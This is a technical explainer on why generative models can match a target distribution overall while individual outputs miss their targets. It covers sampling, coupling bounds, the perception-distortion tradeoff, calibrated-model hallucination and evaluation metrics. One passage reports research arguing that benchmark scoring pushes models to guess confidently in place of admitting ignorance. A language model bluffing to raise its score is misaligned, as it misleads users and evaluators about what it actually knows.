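# Matching a target distribution in aggregate when single outputs miss their targets: language models and other generative systems

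## What is the difference between hitting a target each time and matching it overall?

A generative system is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data. Its users can check whether each output has the property it should have, or whether the properties occur in the right proportions across a whole batch. A batch can pass the second check even if every output in it fails the first.

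Suppose a publisher asks a language model for six short texts, two at each of three reading levels, and then measures each text's actual level.

| Text | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level requested | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Level measured | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The publisher wanted two texts at each level and got two at each level, but none of the six texts has the level requested for it. All six will be mislabeled if they are published with the requested levels as labels, but relabeling each text with its measured level fixes the problem completely.

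Researchers' terms vary, so this section uses the following. An *item* is one output of the model, here a text. Its *item-level target* is the level requested for it, and its *realised value* is the level it actually has. The *target distribution* is the share of the batch that should be at each level, here one third. *Item-level control* is how reliably items match their own targets, and the example has none. *Distribution-level fidelity* is how closely the realised values in the batch follow the target distribution, regardless of which item has which value, and in the example it is perfect. If all six texts were at level 2 instead, two would match their item-level targets, up from none, but the batch would be far from the target distribution.

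### How a language model produces an output

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the choice is random, the same prompt (the text the user supplies) can produce different outputs. An output viewed as one random sample from a distribution is called a *draw*.

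A setting called *temperature* controls how much the outputs vary. The model first computes a raw score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Temperature sampling divides the scores by a number τ before that step:

probabilities = softmax(scores / τ)

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of τ = 1, 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 100, each of the four words has a probability of 0.25. As τ approaches zero, the program ends up choosing the most probable token every time, so the same prompt always produces the same text.

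Temperature can change the mix of outputs without making any single output wrong. When a user asks for a coin flip, either "heads" or "tails" is a valid answer. If a model gives "heads" a probability of 0.7 and "tails" 0.3, the share of heads is about 70% at a temperature of 1, 84% at 0.5, and 100% near zero. Users cannot always adjust the temperature. On Claude Opus 5, a request that sets it to anything but the default returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

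A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Instruction tuning* trains it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, which makes the model much better at doing what a user asks but may make it worse at producing a requested spread of outputs. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared three model families, and in each one the instruction-tuned model followed stated probabilities less closely than its base model.

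Many experiments on this subject also use a *persona*, a description of a person that the researcher puts in the prompt so that the model answers as that person. A persona might give the person's age, education and political party. A model that answers survey questions under a persona is a *simulated respondent*.

### Where the target comes from

In the publisher's case, someone requests a property for each item. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark for such requests that covers language features, sentiment and personality. Its targets range from loose to strict. For redundancy, the text should simply repeat itself more at the loosest level, should restate a point immediately in other words at the middle one, and must contain the characters "(i.e.," at the strictest. A second language model scores each response separately,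 from 0 to 4, for how well it conveys what the request specified, so the benchmark measures item-level control but not the mix of outputs.

Sometimes the item-level target is a fact about the world that the model should reproduce. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party identification of each of 340 people who had answered the 2022 General Social Survey, a survey of the American public. The models then predicted each person's answers to two questions about vaccines. One can compare each prediction with that person's real answer, or ignore who gave which answer and compare only the predicted and actual shares. Huang and Lee call these "separate validation targets". In one case, the question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety,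 a more formal prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual respondents but worsened its match to the overall distribution. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the agreement score rose by only 0.046, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the squared errors of the predictions did not shrink.

In other tasks, single items have no target at all. If a coin should land heads 70% of the time, neither heads nor tails is a mistake on any particular flip. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Sample What You Say* that every outcome with a positive target probability is a valid draw, so sampling has to be checked by how often each outcome appears. They asked a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin that should land heads once in 200 flips, and the model put a probability of 0.678 on heads. A single heads from such a coin is unusual but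 valid, whereas a model that gives heads about two times out of three is not following the stated distribution. Small batches can mislead, since even a perfect 70% coin gives exactly seven heads in ten flips only about 27% of the time.

A prompt can set both a rule for each answer and a target for all the answers together. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose among five options, with half of its answers on option 1, half on option 5 and none on the three in between. It chose option 1 in all 200 calls. Every answer followed the rule against the middle options, which can be checked one answer at a time, but the answers together missed the even split. When they asked for a 70/30 split between two options, A and B, all 200 answers were A.

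Simulated respondents are a harder case, because researchers can interpret the same output in two ways. Suppose a model answers "agree" under the persona of a 60-year-old Republican with a degree. Huang and Lee would treat that answer as a prediction about one actual person, so it is either right or wrong. Jang and colleagues describe the usual practice in survey simulation, which is to treat the answer as one draw from the range of answers that people of that description would give. A single "agree" then cannot be an error by itself, and repeated calls with the same persona ought to vary as much as those people do. Researchers have to decide which interpretation they intend before they can judge how good the answer is.

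### Pointwise and distributional constraints

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) introduced the general form of this distinction to text generation in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. They observed that most earlier work on controlling language models looked at the quality of each individual output. They attributed this partly to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards each output separately. Such a method cannot require that half of all texts have some property.

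Their framework expresses both sorts of demand in the same way. Let φ(x) equal 1 if the text x has a certain property and 0 if it does not. A constraint fixes the average of φ over everything the model might generate:

E[φ(x)] = μ, where x is a draw from the model

Khalifa and colleagues give the example of a model whose texts should all be about sports, while half of them should mention a female character. For sports, μ is 1. An average of ones and zeros can reach 1 only if every value is 1, so every text must be about sports. They call this a *pointwise constraint*. For female characters, μ is 0.5, so any single text may or may not mention one. This is a *distributional constraint*. A target distribution with several categories amounts to several distributional constraints, such as an average of one third for each of the publisher's reading levels.

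One experiment combined both kinds of target, using a version of the language model GPT-2 that wrote biographies. Every biography was supposed to be about someone in sports, and half were supposed to be about women. Training used a method that keeps the new model as close as possible to the old one. It raised the share of sports biographies from 17.5% to 92.9% and the share about women from 7.4% to 31.9%. About seven biographies in a hundred are still not about sports, and a reader could pick those out as faulty. The share about women is still 18 points too low, but no individual biography is wrong for being about a man.

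In the later paper *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) use "pointwise" a little differently, for requirements that must hold for every input a model receives. One example is a model that should refuse harmful requests. They argue that existing methods enforce such requirements only on average over the inputs. But a model can reach an average refusal rate of 90% by refusing each harmful request nine times out of ten, or by always refusing nine of every ten requests and always complying with the tenth. The average refusal rate is a loosened version of a requirement on every request, whereas the 50% share of female characters is itself the goal.

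The same division appears outside language. In *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation*, Huan, Lu and Aeron (2026) work on models that generate scientific data, and use "sample-wise" where others write "pointwise". One application is chaotic physical systems, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. Scientists therefore describe these systems with probabilities, and a good model should reproduce the spread of possible outcomes. Each simulated outcome must also obey the laws of physics, so Huan and colleagues consider matching the distribution alone "rarely sufficient" in this setting.

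Their formulation also shows that the two demands can conflict. Suppose 80% of the training examples satisfy some physical rule, perhaps because the data are noisy, and the user wants 95% of the generated samples to satisfy it. A model that copies the training distribution exactly will fail, because one in five of its samples will break the rule. By their derivation, the best compromise shifts just enough probability from the invalid samples to the valid ones to meet the target, here 15% of the total, and keeps the relative proportions within each group.

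### The four combinations

Success or failure on single items can occur together with success or failure on the mix, and all four cases have everyday counterparts.

| | The mix is right | The mix is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Single items are right** | Every diner gets the dish they ordered, so the kitchen also sends out the right number of each dish. | A client wants only vegetarian dishes, half of them hot. The caterer sends vegetarian dishes, all of them cold. |
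| **Single items are wrong** | A cloakroom attendant hands back every coat, each to the wrong guest. | A waiter brings soup to a whole table at which nobody ordered soup. |

The caterer's case is possible only because "vegetarian" doesn't specify each dish's temperature. When every item has an exact target, and those targets together make up the target distribution, hitting all of them also makes the mix right. If the order has the wrong mix, though, filling it exactly doesn't help. A publisher who needs two texts at each level but orders six at level 1 will have an unusable set even if all six are at that level.

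A correct overall mix guarantees much less about the individual items. If the publisher's original order is filled with two texts at each level, anywhere from zero to six texts can be correct, but not exactly five. If five are correct, the only level left is the one the sixth text needs, so it is correct too.

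## Why can the aggregate be right when single outputs are wrong?

The publisher's batch has two texts at each reading level, but many other batches share those totals. They differ in how often a text requested at a given level is measured at each level.

| | Measured 1 | Measured 2 | Measured 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Requested 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Requested 2** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
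| **Requested 3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

In a batch without errors, the three cells where the levels agree would each contain 2 and the other six would contain 0, but every total would stay the same. The nine inner cells form the *joint distribution*, which records how often each pair of target and realised values occurs together. The totals give the separate distributions of target and realised values, called the *marginals*. Someone who checks only the mix of measured levels sees only the bottom row, which is identical for the perfect batch and the useless one. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a paper on simulated respondents, similarly points out that a model could produce exactly the right collection of answers but attribute them to the wrong people.

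A *coupling* of two distributions is any joint distribution that has them as its marginals. Roch (2023), in *Coupling*, constructs two couplings of the same pair of yes-or-no variables, one in which they are independent and one in which they agree as often as possible. Suppose half of a batch of product reviews should be positive, and 60% turn out positive. If the results are independent of the targets, half of all the reviews will miss their targets. If every review that should be positive is positive, only the surplus 10% will miss. In the worst case, 90% will miss. For a target share p and an actual share q, Levin, in lecture slides also titled *Coupling*, gives the rate of disagreement as p + q − 2pq under independence and |p − q| when agreement is as high as possible.

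### The coupling inequality

The best pairing still has some misses whenever the marginals differ. *Total variation distance* (TV) measures that difference. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The *coupling inequality* makes it a minimum for the share of misses:

P(target ≠ realised value) ≥ TV(target distribution, distribution of realised values)

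A text whose requested and measured levels agree adds equally to the share of texts requested at level 1 and the share measured at level 1. Only misses can make these two shares differ, and the difference can't exceed the share of misses. The same is true for any group of levels. TV is the largest such difference over all groups, so it can't exceed the share of misses either.

Suppose the publisher orders a large batch, a third at each level, and the measured shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The TV is about 0.17, so the publisher can conclude, without checking individual texts, that at least one in six has the wrong level. Roch also proves that some pairing of targets and outputs has exactly this minimum number of misses, so up to 83% of the texts in this batch could be correct.

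The inequality also guarantees that the aggregate is close to its target when nearly all single outputs are right. If 95% of the texts have the requested level, TV is at most 0.05, so no level's share can be off by more than five percentage points. But a matching aggregate doesn't guarantee that single outputs are right, because the inequality allows any share of misses when TV is 0.

Lopsided distributions are a partial exception. If 90% of the items should be positive and 90% are, at most 10% can be wrongly negative and at most 10% wrongly positive, so at least 80% must be hits. This reflects how common the positive value is and has little to do with control, since assigning the same labels at random would produce 82% hits on average.

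Between these limits, the two measures can move in opposite directions. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes two such cases with the model Qwen3-235B-A22B. On a question about immigration, giving the model more information about each person improved its individual accuracy but increased its TV from the real population. It had predicted the answer "Quite good" 4 percentage points too often, and with the extra information the excess grew to 13 points. On a question about media use, more information brought the distribution closer to the real one but lowered individual accuracy. Both cases are consistent with the coupling inequality, which limits how far apart the distributions can be at a given accuracy but doesn't require the two measures to improve together.

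### Squared error when the mean and spread match

Counting hits and misses works when the target is a category. When the target is a number, such as a test score, a small error is better than a large one, so researchers usually average the squared differences between outputs and targets.

Let X be an item's target and Y its output. Suppose the outputs match the population in both mean and standard deviation, σ. Let r be the correlation between X and Y, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Because the means are equal, the mean squared error is just the variance of the difference:

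E[(Y − X)²] = σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

The *constant baseline*, which gives the population average for every item, has a mean squared error of σ². Outputs with the right mean and spread have the same error when their correlation with the targets is r = 0.5. Below that correlation, they predict individual items less accurately than the baseline does.

If a test has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a model's outputs have the same mean and spread but a correlation of only 0.2 with people's real scores, the model's mean squared error is 2 × 100 × (1 − 0.2) = 160. Answering "50" every time would give an error of only 100. A correlation this low is realistic, since *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites an average of about 0.20 for language models imitating specific people on new material.

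The outputs still contain some information, and a user can extract it by pulling them toward the mean. If the outputs have a standard deviation of s instead of 10, and the same correlation, the error is

σ² + s² − 2rσs

which is smallest at s = rσ, where it equals σ²(1 − r²). For the test scores this means s = 2 and an error of 96. In practice, the user keeps a fifth of each output's distance from 50, so an output of 70 becomes a prediction of 54. With any spread above 4, the predictions do worse than the constant baseline.

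| Correlation r | Error with matched mean and spread | Error of the constant baseline | Error of the best linear predictor | Spread of the best linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 100 | 96 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 100 | 36 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

None of these figures depends on the shape of the distribution. If the targets and outputs are jointly normal (the bell curve extended to pairs), the best linear predictor is also the best predictor of any kind that uses the same information.

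These predictions would describe the population very badly, though. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, about 16% of people score above 60. When the predictions have a standard deviation of 2, a score of 60 is five standard deviations above the mean, so a researcher who counted high scorers would find almost none. The matched outputs place the right share of people above 60, but mostly the wrong people. Under the normal assumption, only about 24% of those whose output is above 60 actually score that high, compared with 16% of people chosen at random.

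### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Engineers who restore damaged images ran into another form of this problem. Software that matched the original image most closely, pixel by pixel, tended to produce blurry pictures, while software that produced crisp, natural-looking ones was less accurate. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that better measures of accuracy could not remove this conflict.

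Blau and Michaeli compare two quantities. *Distortion* is the average dissimilarity between each restored image and its own original, so it is an item-level measure. *Perceptual quality* depends on how far the distribution of restored images is from the distribution of natural images, regardless of which original each one came from. Blau and Michaeli relate perceptual quality to a game in which an ideal judge sees one image and guesses whether it is natural or restored. If the two kinds are equally common, the judge is right with probability ½ + ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The judge is therefore right 60% of the time when TV is 0.2 and 50% of the time when TV is 0.

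A limit on distortion restricts how closely even the best restoration method can match the distribution of natural images. Loosening the limit can improve the best achievable match or leave it unchanged, but can't make it worse. Blau and Michaeli also show that, for most common measures of distance between distributions, the smallest achievable distance is a convex function of the distortion limit, so the tradeoff is most severe at its two ends. The result holds for any measure of distortion.

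Averaging explains much of the conflict between minimizing error on each output and matching the distribution. If a smudged digit could be a 3 or an 8, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is a blend of the two, weighted by their probabilities, which looks like neither. Choosing the single most probable image avoids blending but distorts the distribution of outputs in another way. Blau and Michaeli tested this on a set of small images, some showing handwritten digits and some blank. As they added noise, the most probable restoration was increasingly often blank.

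Suppose 70% of people with a certain description agree with a survey statement, and nothing else about them helps predict who does. A model that always answers "agree" is correct for 70% of them, but its answers include no disagreement. A model that answers "agree" with a probability of 0.7 matches the 70/30 split but is correct only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

That second model samples from the correct *conditional distribution*, the distribution of possible targets given all the information the model has. In image restoration, it draws one of the originals that could have led to the damaged picture, each according to its probability. The draws match the population because the real original follows the same distribution.

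Blau and Michaeli prove that sampling an output from the distribution of targets given the input produces exactly twice the minimum mean squared error. For a given input, the real target and the sampled output are independent draws from the same distribution. The minimum error is the variance of that distribution, which is the average squared distance of a draw from the mean. The variance of the difference between two independent draws is the sum of their variances, so the error doubles.

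In the test-score example, the minimum error is 96, so sampling has an error of 192. If a person's predicted score is 54, the method draws a score from a normal distribution with a mean of 54 and a variance of 96. Across the population, the variance of the predictions (4) and the variance of the draws around them (96) add up to the required 100. But the added noise reduces the correlation with the real scores from 0.2 to 0.04.

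### Why 160 doesn't contradict the factor of two

The matched outputs in the example also have the right distribution, and their error is only 160. This is consistent with sampling's larger error, because Blau and Michaeli proved that a perfect match never requires more than twice the minimum error. Sampling reaches that limit, but other methods may stay below it. Blau and Michaeli note that for a single normally distributed quantity, the necessary error can be well under twice the minimum.

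Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the exact cost for squared error:

least error with a perfect match = minimum error + W²

W is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the population and the best predictions. It is the square root of the smallest mean squared difference that any coupling of the two distributions can achieve. For two normal distributions with equal means, W is the difference between their standard deviations. Here that is 10 − 2 = 8, and 96 + 8² = 160.

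The method that achieves 160 multiplies each prediction's distance from the mean by five, so the prediction of 54 goes back to 70. This restores the spread without the noise that sampling adds, which has nothing to do with the person.

Stretched predictions can match the overall distribution, but they always give people with identical inputs identical outputs, because the method involves no chance. If a researcher gives a model the same persona a hundred times to see how much people of that description disagree, stretching produces the same answer every time. Sampling from the correct conditional distribution reproduces the variation both within each description and across the population, but anyone who needs both has to accept the error of 192.

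Freirich and colleagues also describe the outputs between the best prediction and the stretched one. If P is the Wasserstein-2 distance that remains between the outputs and the population, the least possible error in the example is 96 + (8 − P)². Widening the spread from 2 to 3 raises the error by 1 point, from 96 to 97, while widening it from 9 to 10 raises the error by 15 points, from 145 to 160. A user can get the least possible error for any spread in this range by taking a weighted average of the two predictions, without training another model. The midpoint has a spread of 6 and an error of 112, so it recovers half of the missing spread with a quarter of the full increase in error.

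Real systems show the pattern too. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge images fourfold and found that, on each of six measures of distortion, no program produced output that was both accurate and natural-looking. The programs with the most natural-looking output had nearly twice the mean squared error of the most accurate ones. Sampling would increase the error by about as much, but this doesn't prove that the increase was unavoidable. Freirich and colleagues show that sampling is optimal only in special circumstances, such as when the input reveals some components of the target exactly and nothing about the others, and they consider such circumstances unlikely in most practical cases.

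### When the conflict vanishes

A system that is far from the best achievable performance can improve both the accuracy of its single outputs and its match to the target distribution. Blau and Michaeli's tradeoff applies only when no such joint improvement is left. Suppose the test-score model had the right spread and a correlation of 0.2, but its outputs were all shifted up by 10 points. Its error would be 260, and subtracting 10 from every output would cut the error to 160 and correct the distribution.

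There is also no conflict when the input determines the target, because the minimum error is then 0, and so is twice the minimum. Each of the publisher's prompts states the level that the text should have, so a model could in principle get every level right, and therefore the mix as well. The misses there come from poor control. But people of the same age, education and party give different answers, so even an ideal model would face the tradeoff when predicting a particular person's answer from those traits.

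A method that minimises errors can also match the target distribution by coincidence. Blau and Michaeli give the example of a hidden value that is −1 or +1 with equal probability and is observed only after normally distributed noise is added. Choosing the more probable value each time minimises the number of wrong answers and, by symmetry, yields each value half the time. But if +1 has a probability of 60% and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the same rule chooses +1 about 61.6% of the time. Blau and Michaeli prove that whenever the input leaves the target uncertain and only one method minimises the distortion, an arbitrarily small change to the probabilities can make that method miss the population's distribution.

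### Calibrated language models and false statements

Language models have a similar problem with factual statements because some facts appear many times in their training text and others only once. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model whose probabilities agree with the frequencies in real text, in a sense the paper defines, must produce *hallucinations* (plausible but false statements) at some minimum rate.

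The theorem is about *arbitrary* facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. One example, from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), is that Stephen King published *The Shining* in 1977. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is *systematic*, because a model can learn how to compare numbers. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts.

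Their definition of calibration extends a familiar idea about weather forecasts, that it should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, they group together all the statements that it generates with the same probability. The model is *calibrated* if, in each group, the average frequency of those statements in real text equals that probability. *Miscalibration* is the TV between the model's distribution and the real one, after averaging the real frequencies within each group. (Their general version groups statements by ranges of probability.)

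A model can be calibrated on a group of statements even if most of them are false. Suppose a model generates each of 100 statements with probability 0.001, and that real text contains no errors. Ten of the statements are true and each has a frequency of 0.01 in real text, while the other ninety are false and never appear there. The group's total is 10% in both the model's output and real text, so the model is perfectly calibrated on it. Yet nine out of ten statements the model generates from the group are false.

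How often this must happen depends on how much of real text consists of facts absent from the training data. Kalai and Vempala use an estimate from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which says that the probability that the next observation is new is close to the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. If a million training documents contain one fact each, and 200,000 of these facts appear only once, about 20% of the facts in new documents will be absent from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore assign roughly 20% of its probability to unseen statements. Because the model cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, most of that 20% goes to false statements.

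In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over possible sets of training data:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million documents, 20% of the facts appear once in them, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, then at least 19.3% of the model's statements will be false.

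The proof assumes unusually favourable conditions, in which each document contains at most one relevant fact, none of the training data are false, the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, and the model generates text without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala chose these conditions because a model that must make errors in an ideal setting is unlikely to do better in a realistic one. The proof depends more on two further assumptions. False statements must greatly outnumber facts, and the training data must not indicate which unseen statements are more likely to be true or more common. The second assumption fails if, for example, people eat predictable lunches, because a model can learn their habits and guess correctly.

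How much this matters depends on the claim. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the claim that its hallucination rate roughly equals the share of unseen facts. It also examines a weaker version of the theorem, in which unseen statements are equally likely to be true but may differ in how common they are. In that version, the error term grows with the size of the training data, and the bound no longer constrains the hallucination rate once the number of documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements divided by the number of facts.

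A model that only repeated its training documents would never state a falsehood, but it would give no probability to the unseen facts that make up 20% of real text. Its miscalibration would be at least 0.2, which cancels the 0.2 in the bound. A model that matched the distribution of true text exactly would also make no errors, because that distribution contains only facts, but no learner can achieve an exact match from a limited sample. Calibration is a looser match that a learner can achieve, and it allows false statements as long as the group averages are right.

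### Models that can decline to answer

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) limits the claim that hallucination is unavoidable to base models, although the title of the 2024 paper, which shares two of its authors, suggests a general claim. The counterexample is a system that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Because it never states a falsehood, the theorem implies that it can't be calibrated, but most users would lose nothing by that.

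Kalai and colleagues also explain why base models tend to be calibrated. Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, penalises the model for giving low probability to the text it is trained on. If the model gives too much or too little total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling all those probabilities down or up by a common factor would reduce the penalty, and training tends to find such simple improvements. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 fit this account, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The tests support the account only indirectly, because calibration on four given options is different from calibration over everything a model might write.

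The 2025 theorem covers prompts and the option of answering "I don't know", and it fixes a practical weakness in the 2024 bound. Every birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the third term of the 2024 bound would be 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the guarantee almost useless. The corresponding term in the new bound is 2/364, or about 0.005. If 20% of the training examples are birthdays that occur only once, a calibrated base model trained on 100 million examples will give a wrong date for at least 18% of the prompts. Kalai and colleagues show that the bound is nearly the best possible, because some calibrated learner has an error rate at most slightly above the share of facts seen once.

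Later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

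### Testing the bound

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with simple models that generate a film's entry (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) by choosing each element based only on the one before it. Such a model can produce a plausible falsehood by starting with one film's cast and ending with another film's director. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate stayed well below the share of facts seen once, as the bound allows, because miscalibration also grew.

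They then made some models deliberately less calibrated while keeping the share of facts seen once constant. Counting about 6% of the training examples an extra time cut hallucinations by half in some cases. In a second set of experiments, they trained four small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on invented biographies. When they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training the smallest model, T5-Small, its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although ordinary training would have kept improving it.

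The results support the direction of the theorem, but Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied with the model and the data. In two GPT-2 models, repeating examples reduced hallucinations by 8% to 10% when done at the start of training but increased them when done at the end. They also warn that a model may state the repeated facts too often when it writes freely. A larger share of its statements would then be true, but the mix of facts would be further from that of the real text.

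## How are item-level control and distribution-level fidelity measured?

Researchers have several scores for item-level control and several for distribution-level fidelity, and each score responds to some mistakes and ignores others.

### Scores for single items

The *hit rate* is the share of items whose realised value equals the target or falls within a permitted band around it. For the publisher's six texts, the hit rate is 0. It treats a text one level off the same as a text two levels off, so researchers often add the *mean absolute error* when the values have an order. Here the errors are 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1 levels, so the mean absolute error is 1.33 levels.

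*Quadratic weighted kappa* compares the squared errors with those that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (mean squared error) ÷ (average mean squared error under random pairing of the same outputs and targets)

A kappa of 1 means that every item matches its target, 0 means that the pairing is no better than chance, and a negative value means that it is worse than chance. The six texts have a mean squared error of 2, and random pairing would average 1.33, so kappa is −0.5.

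The correlation between requested and measured levels is also −0.5. Kappa and correlation are equal when outputs and targets have the same mean and spread, but they differ if a model has a constant bias. If the scale had a fourth level and every text had come out exactly one level too hard, the correlation would be 1, kappa would be 0.57 and the hit rate would still be 0.

Correlations are harder to interpret when the items come from several questions. Suppose three questions have average answers of 20, 50 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and people's answers to each have a standard deviation of 10. A predictor that gives everyone the question's average has a correlation of 0.93 with the real answers across all three questions pooled together. That correlation comes entirely from differences between the questions' averages. Within any one question, the predictions are all the same, so they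 can't distinguish one person from another.

This happens with real data too. For each of 1,567 people, *Item-Mean Surrogates* correlated predicted answers with the person's actual answers across questions. GPT-4.1's predictions, made with a detailed persona for each person, had an average correlation of 0.350. The average of other people's answers to the same question did better, at 0.415, without using any information about the person.

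Computing the correlation separately for each question removes this advantage. Another solution is to subtract each question's average human answer from both the real answers and the predictions before pooling them. The result depends on which averages are subtracted, because a model's averages may differ from the human ones. When *Item-Mean Surrogates* subtracted the model's own averages from its predictions instead, the squared correlation rose from 4.4% to 5.7%.

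*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) uses the squared correlation as an upper limit on how much simulated answers can reduce the variance of an estimate based on human answers. A correlation below 0.1 therefore allows a reduction of less than 1%. In one experiment on how the framing of a choice affects people, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among real people and 0.94 in the simulation, but the adjusted correlation between individual people's answers and those of their simulated counterparts was 0.003.

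### Scores for the mix

In surveys, total variation distance (TV) can be read as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for one group's distribution to match another's (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026, *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*). In the paper's example, a question about paying bills, 34% of the population worry a lot, 40% a little and 26% not at all. Among people earning at least $100,000, the shares are 12%, 43% and 45%. The TV is 0.22, so 22% of the high earners would have to answer differently to match the population.

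TV doesn't depend on the order of the options. Moving 22% of people from "a lot" to "a little" gives the same TV as moving them to "not at all". The *Wasserstein-1 distance* accounts for order by measuring the smallest average distance the answers would have to move to match the target. For options one step apart, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative shares, here 0.22 + 0.19 = 0.41 steps. It requires meaningful distances between options, so it suits reading levels but not political parties. It also gives the same result whether 10% of the answers move four steps or 40% move one step.

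*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 and responds strongly when a rare value disappears. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence is 0.052 if an option's share drops from 10% to 0, but only 0.007 if it rises from 50% to 60%. TV is 0.1 in both cases. Like TV, Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order of the options, and its values can't be converted directly into a number of people or texts. Some papers report its square root, which is much larger than the divergence itself when differences are small.

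The table compares the publisher's batch with one in which all six texts are at level 2.

| Score | Right mix, every text wrong | All texts at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0 | 0.33 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | −0.5 | 0 |
| Correlation | −0.5 | undefined |
| TV | 0 | 0.67 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.46 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 0 | 0.67 |

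For ordered values, the mean absolute error can't be lower than the Wasserstein-1 distance, much as the share of misses can't be lower than TV. The uniform batch is at this minimum, so exchanging its texts among the requests can't lower the error. In the other batch, exchanging texts could lower it from 1.33 to 0.

### The sampling floor

Even a model that follows its target distribution exactly will rarely match it in a finite batch. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.05. A normally distributed quantity is on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so a perfect coin has an expected TV of about 0.04. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give a general approximation for n draws from a distribution with shares pᵢ:

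expected TV ≈ ½ √(2/(πn)) × Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

This *sampling floor* falls with the square root of the number of draws, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1,600 flips. It also rises with the number of options. With four equally likely options, the floor is about 0.07 for 100 draws and 0.15 for 20. Raw TV scores therefore can't be compared across tasks with different numbers of options or draws.

Arabi and colleagues correct for this by reporting *excess TV*. They simulate a perfect sampler with the same target and number of draws and subtract its expected TV from the model's. A model that samples perfectly has an average excess of 0.

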